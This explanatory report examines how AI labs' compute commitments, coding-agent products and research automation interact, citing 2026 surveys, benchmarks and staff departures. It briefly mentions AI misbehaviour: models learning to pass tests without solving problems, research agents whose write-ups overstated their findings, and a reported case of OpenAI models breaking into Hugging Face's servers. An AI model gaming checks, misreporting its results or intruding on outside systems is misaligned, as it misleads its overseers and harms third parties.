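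Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier labs' compute. OpenAI's experience since then suggests that this depends on the lab. In early December it was still trying to close a funding round it had already scaled back to $20 billion, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Investors can also see that its losses are many times Anthropic's. A lab's sales affect how much it can borrow and on what terms, as well as how much it can spend from its own revenue.

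### Why ordering chips early obliges a lab to keep selling

Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it. Around the start of 2025, when its revenue was a small fraction of what it is now, it ordered the chips that arrived in early 2026. Once a lab has placed such an order, its compute bill no longer depends on how many customers it has.

This works well when demand is higher than expected. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Sales surged, while long-term compute costs stayed as planned. In the third quarter the figure fell to about $1.70, as Anthropic paid extra for chips at short notice. That high price is a reason to order more in advance.

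Ordering too much compute is more dangerous than ordering too little. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion this year, expects ten times as much next year, and orders $70 billion of compute. If revenue grows only fivefold, which is still extraordinary for almost any company, the lab will earn $50 billion and owe $70 billion. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave much the same example in a podcast early in 2026 and said a lab in this position would go bankrupt.

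Tom's Hardware added up the deals in Anthropic's October prospectus and reached $782 billion to $807 billion, a range that depends partly on how it interpreted minimums, maximums and estimates. A week later, Anthropic gave its own total of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, over periods of up to two decades. OpenAI told investors in February that its compute would cost around $600 billion, and a presentation in July put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

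The timing of the payments matters more than the total. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. If sales stayed at their third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue in that time would be about $68 billion, so compute payments would leave nothing for staff or partners. About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, which averages roughly $116 billion a year after the first twelve months.

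Anthropic could survive a bad year or two on the cash it holds. It can also cancel some contracts. Either side can end its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the chips, and it can leave those contracts only in narrow circumstances, such as a serious breach by the supplier.

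A lab with too many chips could rent them out instead of selling AI products. SpaceXAI's parent company already does this, and its customers include Anthropic and Google. However, a lab would most want to rent out its chips when demand for its own models was lower than expected. If demand for AI had weakened generally, rental prices would probably have fallen too.

Because of these commitments, even a lab that cares mainly about research depends on its products. It orders enough chips for the research it wants to do two years from now, and then needs customers, or investors who expect customers to come, to pay for them.

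### What does a researcher's use of AI cost the lab?

OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of tokens a day in October 2026, at public list prices. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September figure as $1,500. The cost to OpenAI depends on what else it could have used the chips for (the opportunity cost).

If every chip is busy and customers are waiting, OpenAI can run the researcher's agents only by turning away customers who would have paid up to $2,400 for the same tokens. The agents then cost OpenAI the lost revenue, which is close to the list price, or somewhat lower if those customers would have received a discount.

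If some of the chips are idle, say at three in the morning, the same work costs OpenAI only the electricity and upkeep needed to run them. No customer is waiting to use them, and OpenAI owes the rent either way. Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit on this cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue, so at that ratio $2,400 of tokens would cost about $360. That figure is too high for idle chips because it includes rent, though OpenAI's own costs may be higher than Anthropic's.

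When chips are short, a lab can also rent more. The researcher's agents then cost whatever the extra chips cost. That may be well above the usual rate, as Anthropic found in the third quarter, but a lab would pay it only to avoid losing something worth more.

During 2026 the first case was probably more common than the second. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Anthropic's shortage and its expensive short-term contracts fit that finding.

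Chips that customers don't need may not stay idle for long. In August, OpenAI put security restrictions on work with its Astra model, and within a week the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. According to OpenAI, an increase in similar work on other models made up for about 85% of the fall. So a researcher's agents may often be using chips that another researcher's experiment would have used, in which case the lab loses whatever that experiment would have found.

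These amounts are still modest compared with a lab's whole budget, but they are growing very fast. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day in October, up from $11,000 in September. Out of every 100 researchers, ten used at least $23,000 a day and another forty used at least the median of $2,400, so the average was at least $3,260. For every thousand researchers, that comes to at least $0.8 billion over 250 working days, at list price, compared with a compute budget of about $50 billion.

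Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the trend in the same list-price terms. Five more doublings would bring the cost for those thousand researchers to about $26 billion a year, more than half of the 2026 budget. OpenAI's real cost would be lower, but growth at this rate can't continue for long without taking a noticeable share of chips from customers or experiments.

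### What would researchers give up to keep their agents?

High use alone does not show that the agents are worth their cost, because the researchers do not pay for them. To better estimate the agents' value, OpenAI surveyed researchers on what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of their team's headcount. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 101 respondents.

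Taken literally, the first answer means that a team with agents and 70% of its compute would do about as well as one with all of its compute and no agents. If output rose in proportion to compute, agents would raise it by about 43% (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). The same calculation for headcount gives 67%. Both figures are probably too high, because a team that lost compute or people would drop its least useful work first. It would lose less than a proportional share of its output, so agents would have less to make up for.

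The answers also suggest that researchers consider compute harder to replace than colleagues, since they would give up a smaller share of it. This makes sense if agents can write code that a colleague would have written but cannot supply the chips for an experiment. Agents could therefore increase competition for chips, because researchers who write code faster have more experiments to run.

The survey has weaknesses as a measure of value. Nobody actually lost compute or colleagues. The respondents had built their working habits around agents, so their answers may partly reflect the temporary disruption of losing a familiar tool. A team might also get by for three months without people it would badly miss over a year.

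Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that in a smaller OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer together with an AI model from 2024. They may have preferred the newest model because it could do more work, even if they thought an engineer would do any single piece of it better. In October, the typical researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts per calendar day, more than one engineer could work.

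## Why are coding agents both a leading product and the main research tool?

OpenAI's researchers would give up colleagues to keep their coding agents, which include Codex, a product the company also sells. Anthropic's researchers use Claude Code, which anyone can buy. AI research involves a lot of ordinary programming, so an agent that can find a bug in a bank's software can often find one in a training run too.

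But researchers also have to choose experiments, recognise dead ends and invent new methods. Current agents are much less dependable at some of this.

### From internal tool to product

Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the first version of Claude Code in September 2024. He later told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that about half of the company's engineers were using it within five days of an internal release that November. Some colleagues wondered whether to sell it, since keeping it internal might give Anthropic an advantage over other labs. The company went ahead partly because it expected to learn about its models' safety from how people used the tool. In February 2025 it released an early version to the public as a research preview.

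At OpenAI, competition played a larger part. The company first used the name Codex for a 2021 model that suggested code as a programmer typed. Calvin French-Owen, who helped build the current agent of that name, wrote after leaving OpenAI that staff had several internal coding tools by February 2025, and that the company felt pressure to launch one of its own. The team launched Codex in May 2025, seven weeks after writing its first lines of code.

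Before the research preview, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. Even for merged code, 80% is probably too low, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the code not credited to Claude includes some that other software generated automatically.

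The share of code that AI writes is not the same as the share of the work it does, though. An engineer who spends a morning deciding what to build and then has Claude write it adds nothing to the human share of the code.

The number of lines of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, when people pasted in code that Claude suggested. It began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code itself, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Running code makes a large difference because it lets the agent see whether its work has failed and try again.

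### How the product and the research feed each other

The link between sales and research begins with training, because a computer can check many programming tasks automatically. SWE-bench, a standard test, gives a model a real codebase and bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. In two years, scores rose from low single digits to about as high as the test allows. A lab can use the same kind of check as the reward in reinforcement learning, which lets it train a model on a vast number of attempts without paying a person to grade them. When OpenAI launched Codex, it said it had trained the underlying model this way on real programming tasks, so that the model would keep running tests until its code passed.

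Code can be checked by running tests, while a person or another model has to judge a business plan or a research proposal. Tests can miss errors, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. But they are cheap and quick to run, which helps explain why coding improved so early.

Customers then pay for the skill. Automatic checks probably help here too, because a buyer can run the tests instead of taking the agent's work on trust. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion, out of about $14 billion for the whole company. Anthropic also earned API revenue from other companies' coding tools.

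Customers can also expose faults in a coding agent. Thousands of companies have old, badly documented or unusual software, and an agent that works well on a lab's own code may fail on theirs. The lab can learn about these failures from complaints and cancellations, or by reviewing customers' sessions if they allow it.

Whether a lab may train on those sessions depends on the type of account. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people with free, Pro and Max accounts, including those who use Claude Code, whether it could train on their new chats and coding sessions. The change did not apply to business plans or the API. OpenAI similarly may train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but by default it does not train on data from its API or business products. Much of the code these agents write for companies therefore stays out of training. Neither lab has said how much the permitted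 sessions improve its coding agents.

The improved agent then speeds up the lab's own engineering. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little background. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours and would normally have taken two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions.

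Researchers can also hand over a batch of experiments. In a message quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.5*, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that several colleagues had given GPT-5.5 only a broad algorithmic idea, left it to run variations overnight, and woken to finished results without having touched any code.

Some of the benefit goes back to customers. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's API a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change to its code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

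A lab could do much of this without customers. It could train on programming tests, have its staff find the faults and use the agent in its own research. Anthropic already studies its researchers' Claude Code sessions and drew on them for its test of next steps. There is little public evidence that customers' use improves the agents, but Anthropic's accounts clearly show the revenue from customers. So customers may contribute more to research by paying for chips than through what the lab learns from them.

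### How often do the agents succeed at research work?

Anthropic co-founder Clark argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that researchers have already automated a major component of AI research, because AI now writes much of the code and increasingly tests and checks it. The evidence from OpenAI's records of its own researchers' requests is more mixed.

OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned some of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers chose to delegate. The success rate could rise without any change in the model if researchers have learned which requests tend to fail, though the figures could also understate the model's progress if their requests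 have become more ambitious.

The rates also vary widely by type of work. The figures below for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the others come from OpenAI.

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
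| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

TechRadar gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Skill at programming does not carry over evenly, since writing serving code ranks last. Task length may explain part of the difference, because answering a technical question presumably takes less time than changing the system that serves millions of customers. Serving code is probably also harder to check, since an ordinary test could miss a fault that appears only under heavy load or as a slight loss of speed. The low rate means that agents need the most help with the research task closest to the product.

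The 29% for building environments matters because reinforcement learning needs a supply of these practice settings, so a lab that wanted AI to train its successor would need AI that could build them reliably. A person with AI tools can produce them in bulk, as one participant in the Georgetown workshop did. But an agent working alone has to decide what should count as success and prevent a model from earning the score by cheating, with no test written in advance to check that work.

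Anthropic's figures look better than OpenAI's. On its staff's most open-ended Claude Code tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged those sessions and counted a success only when the agent clearly finished the job without needing correction. Anthropic and OpenAI sort tasks differently and use different judges, so the gap between their figures is weak evidence of which agent is better.

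Both companies' figures come from everyday work, where agents do much worse than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents' success rate drops below 80% once tasks take longer than about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours.

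Part of this gap exists because METR bases its benchmark on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, while an expert who already knows the code could be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. Benchmarks also consist mostly of tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while researchers' requests are often messy and hard to mark.

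### Tests with a score to raise

The best models now beat skilled people at research tasks that have a clear score. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

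Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean that Claude can make a real training run 52 times faster. Comparing models is more informative, because each one started from the same code. The comparison shows very fast progress at speeding up code, which is one part of research and also a service that customers with slow software would pay for.

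Speeding up code is mostly an engineering problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define "research taste" as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their test gives a model the problem and measures how well it designs experiments and interprets the results.

Two agents split the work so that the tested model's programming skill doesn't affect the result. The model under test describes each experiment in words and never writes the code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, builds the experiment, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. The model under test then chooses the next experiment. It has 40 hours of chip time to use within 120 hours. The eight tasks include selecting data for pre-training, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts.

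Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia. Each expert read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, then worked with the same coding agent and under the same limits, but designed and interpreted experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard.

The main measure is how much chip time a model needs to match the expert's score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient, which would mean matching the expert's final result in about 17 hours instead of 40. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did. The estimate of efficiency is rough because there were only eight tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 might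 be only slightly more efficient than the experts.

By this measure, frontier models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved faster at reaching an expert's result quickly than at going beyond it. Greater efficiency would still be valuable to a lab short of chips, because the lab could learn the same things from fewer experiments.

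Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check. Anthropic's April experiment also gave its Claude agents a fixed score to raise.

### Tests that need more than a high score

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent something new. An agent has to discover a training technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent human paper, which the agent has not seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

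GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The agents' write-ups also overstated their findings. Two newer models came closer to matching the technique, but they already knew about it, so their results are weaker evidence that agents can invent such a technique themselves.

This was only one technique, and it was hard to match because a published method is usually an idea that worked after its authors and many other researchers had tried ideas that did not. Most human researchers would probably also fail to match it in the same time. But frontier labs need some of their ideas to be that good, and the agents' best attempt fell far short.

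Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole research projects without a score to improve. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to control the "personas" a language model adopts. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credit and access to chips. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

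Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but programming was not the problem. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments and checks with almost no technical help. Before the trial, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents began with ideas much like the original authors' but dropped them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and finished exploring after five hours. The agent working on tables tried six signals from inside the model and found none that worked. It then concluded that no such signal would help, which its human reviewer called "a huge leap".

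One of the AI reviewers available to the agents had pointed out the same flaw. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to return to an earlier idea or run a better experiment. They also left more than half of their API credit unspent.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them stricter. But a second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own Codex software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so it is less likely that one model or the software around it caused the failures.

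### Why do the results differ?

Quick feedback explains much of the difference. An agent trying to speed up code can soon test whether its last change helped. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a failed experiment could mean that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small to tell, and the agent usually abandoned the idea. Training on problems with a clear pass or fail gives a model little practice at telling these apart.

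But a measurable goal was not enough in Epoch's test. One likely reason is that agents can speed up code through many small changes that each help, while a new training technique may bring no benefit until every part is in place. An agent that keeps only the changes that help immediately could miss such a technique, however many experiments it ran.

The tests also use very different human baselines. Anthropic's speed test uses a few hours of one skilled person's work. TasteVal uses the best of a few experts' attempts, each limited to 40 hours of chip time on an unfamiliar task. Epoch used a successful published technique, and Kirgis and colleagues used research that had taken months. An agent could beat an expert's first week of work on a problem and still fall far short of what the expert would achieve in a year.

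Opus 5.5, which set the TasteVal record, is also newer than the models that failed the tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues, so it might do better on both. But TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a question or write a convincing paper, so the record is not strong evidence that Opus 5.5 can do either.

Anthropic's test of next steps fits the same pattern, since Claude did far better against researchers' weak choices than against their strong ones. An agent with this record can more easily rescue a struggling project than improve a well-run one.

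How much these weaknesses hold back a lab depends on the kind of research it does. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development requires open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores. Anthropic thinks most progress is incremental. If that is right, the skills customers already pay for cover a large part of the work, and people could do the rest by choosing which scores to raise.

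### Could labs train agents to judge research?

Labs might be able to improve agents' judgement as they improved their coding, if they could find a reliable way to score it. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer that could tell good research from bad might allow rapid progress through reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts did, but both papers in the trial were bad, so it could not show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

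*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement more directly. Models were shown 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. A lab that used such a model as the judge in training would often reward the wrong proposal. Even a model that matched expert opinion perfectly would sometimes be wrong about which research succeeds.

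Customers would pay for better judgement too. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met its standard for an employee. Like a lab, a company that uses an agent for a long project wants it to notice when an approach has failed. So labs have a commercial reason to work on the poor judgement that limits their agents in research, although business tasks and AI experiments may call for different kinds of judgement.

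At OpenAI, agents have recently begun to help develop ideas as well as carry them out. Infobae reports that the pre-training researchers behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea alone but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety monitoring researchers still credited people with every idea they named.

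## Do products distract a lab from research?

People still supply most of the central ideas in OpenAI's newest models, so a lab's progress depends partly on how free its researchers are to pursue new ideas. Products can reduce that freedom by taking up chips, staff and managers' time. They can also provide the money and practical tests that research needs.

### How a product could slow research

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab he co-founded solely to build a safe superintelligence. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a lab with customers needs a large staff of engineers and salespeople and puts much of its research into product features. He said such a lab also works on more kinds of model, such as ones for images and video, which leaves each line of research a smaller share of the compute.

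Frequent releases can also discourage riskier research. Suppose a team can either tune the current training method, which is certain to improve the next model slightly, or try a new method with a one-in-ten chance of a large improvement after two years. The new method might be worth more on average. But a lab that releases a model every quarter would release eight in those two years, and the team would most likely have contributed to none of them. If a rival has just released a better model, the team's manager has good reason to choose the tuning.

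### The disputes at OpenAI

The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report from February that drew on ten current and former employees, describes how OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and people close to the company said that those working on anything other than language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. OpenAI was under pressure from rivals, and in December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks.

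The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected. Sora and DALL-E were themselves products, so these complaints were partly about which product mattered most.

The most prominent departure came in January 2026, when Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left OpenAI. Tworek had run the reasoning team and belonged to the core group behind o1 and o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without forgetting what it has already learned. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more staff and compute, and that this ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

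Products are only part of the explanation for Tworek's exit. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language models were more promising. A lab with no customers would also have had to choose between the two approaches, because its chips would also be limited. Competition may have made OpenAI less willing to back both.

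Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the claim that the company was neglecting long-term work. He said that foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that researchers rather than managers had started hundreds of its projects. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates that research of every kind made up only about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. Either the share had risen since, or Chen was counting much ordinary model development as foundational. Hundreds of long-term projects on language models would also not help a researcher who wanted to work on something else.

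Two other departures in the same report had different causes. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, had to protect the mental health of users who were growing attached to ChatGPT. Two people familiar with the exit called that mission "impossible". A popular product created a research problem that a lab without customers would not have had. But Vallone moved to Anthropic, which also sells a chatbot. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left after suggesting that OpenAI's economic research was becoming promotional.

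### Departures from other labs

In a similar reorganisation in October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, its long-standing research group, but spared the new team building its next large models. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR, left around the end of the year to start a lab called AMI. As with Tworek, commercial pressure and scientific disagreement are hard to separate as reasons for his departure, because LeCun had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level AI.

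Fortune (2026) reported in September that Ineffable Intelligence had hired several researchers from Google DeepMind. The start-up has a narrower aim than Google DeepMind, which is to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. One of the researchers, Oh, had used AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms in 2025. The hires show that a new lab can attract such people, but not that Google's products drove them away.

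The best-known resignation at Anthropic in 2026 was about safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* reports that Jacob Coxon left in September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had acted responsibly after OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

People also move to companies with products. Daniel Gross, SSI's co-founder and first chief executive, left for Meta in 2025. But resignations are a poor measure of distraction, because researchers who are content with a lab's priorities have no reason to tell the press.

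### What OpenAI cut in 2026

Weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI began to cut consumer products. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes most of the changes. Business Today (2026) also reports the merger of three apps, announced a week earlier.

| Product | What OpenAI decided in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sora, a video app launched in September 2025 | Close it |
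| Video in ChatGPT | Not offer it |
| Shopping in ChatGPT | Help people browse products, and move away from handling purchases |
| ChatGPT desktop app, Codex and web browser | Merge them into one "superapp" |
| Advertisements in ChatGPT | Keep testing them |

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff that the company was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users. In an internal message quoted in AI Magazine's *Why is OpenAI Scrapping its AI Video Platform Sora?*, Simo acknowledged that spreading work across too many apps had slowed the company down and made it harder to reach the quality it wanted. However, Simo was describing products that interfered with one another, and did not mention research.

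OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora. It used a great deal of compute and lost money. Axios also points to complaints about deepfakes and unauthorised videos of public figures, and OpenAI had reason to end that controversy before a share sale.

OpenAI closed Sora as a product but kept the research behind it. In a statement printed in TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*, the company cited growing demand for compute and said the Sora research team would go on simulating the physical world, now to advance robotics. But OpenAI folded its science team into other units. AI Productivity's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora and Loses Two Leaders in Push Toward Enterprise*, which relies on a TechCrunch report, describes that team as doing longer-term research with little prospect of early revenue. Kevin Weil, who led the science team, left the company, as did Bill Peebles, who had led Sora.

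OpenAI said it made these cuts because it was short of chips and wanted to win business customers. The timing is also consistent with making them for the sake of the automated researcher. In the same month, the company was calling that project its "North Star", and The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reported that the automated research intern was Pachocki's main focus. The stated reasons suited the research goal mainly because Codex serves both business customers and research. OpenAI has not published how many chips the closures freed, or whether researchers or customers got them.

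The work cut in early 2026 helped neither the main products nor the automated researcher. It included a consumer video app, but also continual learning and a science team. A lab that wanted to automate research as fast as possible might have made much the same cuts.

By the autumn OpenAI was adding products again. thezvi's *AI #188* describes one of them, Dots, an always-on agent for Pro subscribers. A hardware device is also planned, but it will not ship before March 2027, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Altman has ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026. He cited safety, and told CNBC that he wanted to "focus on the mission" without the challenges of a newly public company. If he expects a listing to take his attention, other commercial duties presumably take some of it too. Money may also have influenced his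 decision, because OpenAI's second-quarter operating loss, which The Wall Street Journal had put at $12.3 billion, would have made the shares harder to sell.

### What products give research in return

A benchmark covers only the problems its designers thought of. Patel gave Sutskever an argument for releasing AI, comparing it with aircraft and the Linux operating system. He argued that both became much more reliable mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Chen similarly said that real-world use gives OpenAI's researchers faster feedback and makes their work more rigorous.

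A planned launch can impose some of this discipline before any customer sees the model. In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its best model, because it often ignored instructions. That fault would also make the model a poor research assistant. But OpenAI's researchers might have found it just as quickly, since they use the company's agents all day.

The evidence that products attract money is much stronger. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion in January 2026, largely because businesses wanted Claude for coding. In May it raised $65 billion in a single round. Kotite and Rosenberg, partners at a firm that invests in AI, wrote in *Radical Reads* that researcher-led labs founded to pursue new ideas had together raised more than $40 billion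 since 2024.

Sales probably help with hiring too, because a lab that is growing fast can offer valuable shares and plenty of chips. Some recruits join to build products. OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the popular agent OpenClaw, in February 2026.

A lab can also choose products that suit its research. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI had concentrated so heavily on coding partly because it wanted to build an automated researcher. Work on a coding agent improves a tool that every researcher uses, while work on a video app's social features helps almost none of them. Anthropic has kept closer to coding than OpenAI, and in the second quarter of 2026 it earned $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Its narrower range of products evidently did not prevent that lead, though it does not explain all of it.

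How much products distract a lab from research therefore depends a good deal on which ones it sells. But even a well-chosen product cannot remove the pressure to release something every few months. If anything, a successful coding agent strengthens the case for improving today's language models and leaves fewer resources for someone like Tworek who wants to try another approach.

### Safe Superintelligence

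SSI is the clearest attempt to do without products. Sutskever, Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in June 2024 with what NVIDIA (2026) calls "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion at a $32 billion valuation but released no notable models or papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

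Sutskever gave Patel reasons for and against a lab releasing nothing until late. The main reason to wait, he said, is that a company in the market has to join a "rat race" that forces it to make difficult trade-offs. A lab that stays out can concentrate on research and appear only when it is ready.

Sutskever gave two reasons the plan might change. The first is that superintelligence might take a long time. He didn't say why that would matter, but presumably a lab with no income would have to keep finding investors. The second is that people need to see powerful AI to understand it. He argued that reading an essay about what AI will do has much less effect than watching AI do it. He expected that once AI was visibly powerful, governments and the public would want to act, and companies would become far more careful about safety.

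Sutskever said that over the previous year he had come to think it more important to release AI gradually and in advance, and that this might change SSI's plans. He expected a gradual release even under the original plan. He compared a new superintelligence to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little and has to learn each job by doing it. On this view, some of the learning can happen only after release, so a lab that delays its products will still have to work with users eventually.

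Sutskever also argued that SSI had more compute for research than its funding suggested. It had raised $3 billion at the time. Its rivals had more money, but they had to spend much of it on serving customers. Patel objected that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that OpenAI spread that money over many projects.

Figures published since then support Patel's view. At the rate Anthropic was spending on research compute in the first half of 2026, all the money SSI has ever raised would last about seven months. Serving customers takes chips from research, but Anthropic's customers have paid for far more chips than they use.

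Sutskever's better argument is that a new idea may not need much compute. Researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current AI boom in 2012, on two graphics chips. The team that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips for any experiment in its 2017 paper. But Sutskever agreed with Patel that people recognised the transformer's importance only as it kept working at larger scales. So a small lab may find such an idea and still be unable to tell it from dozens of others that will fail.

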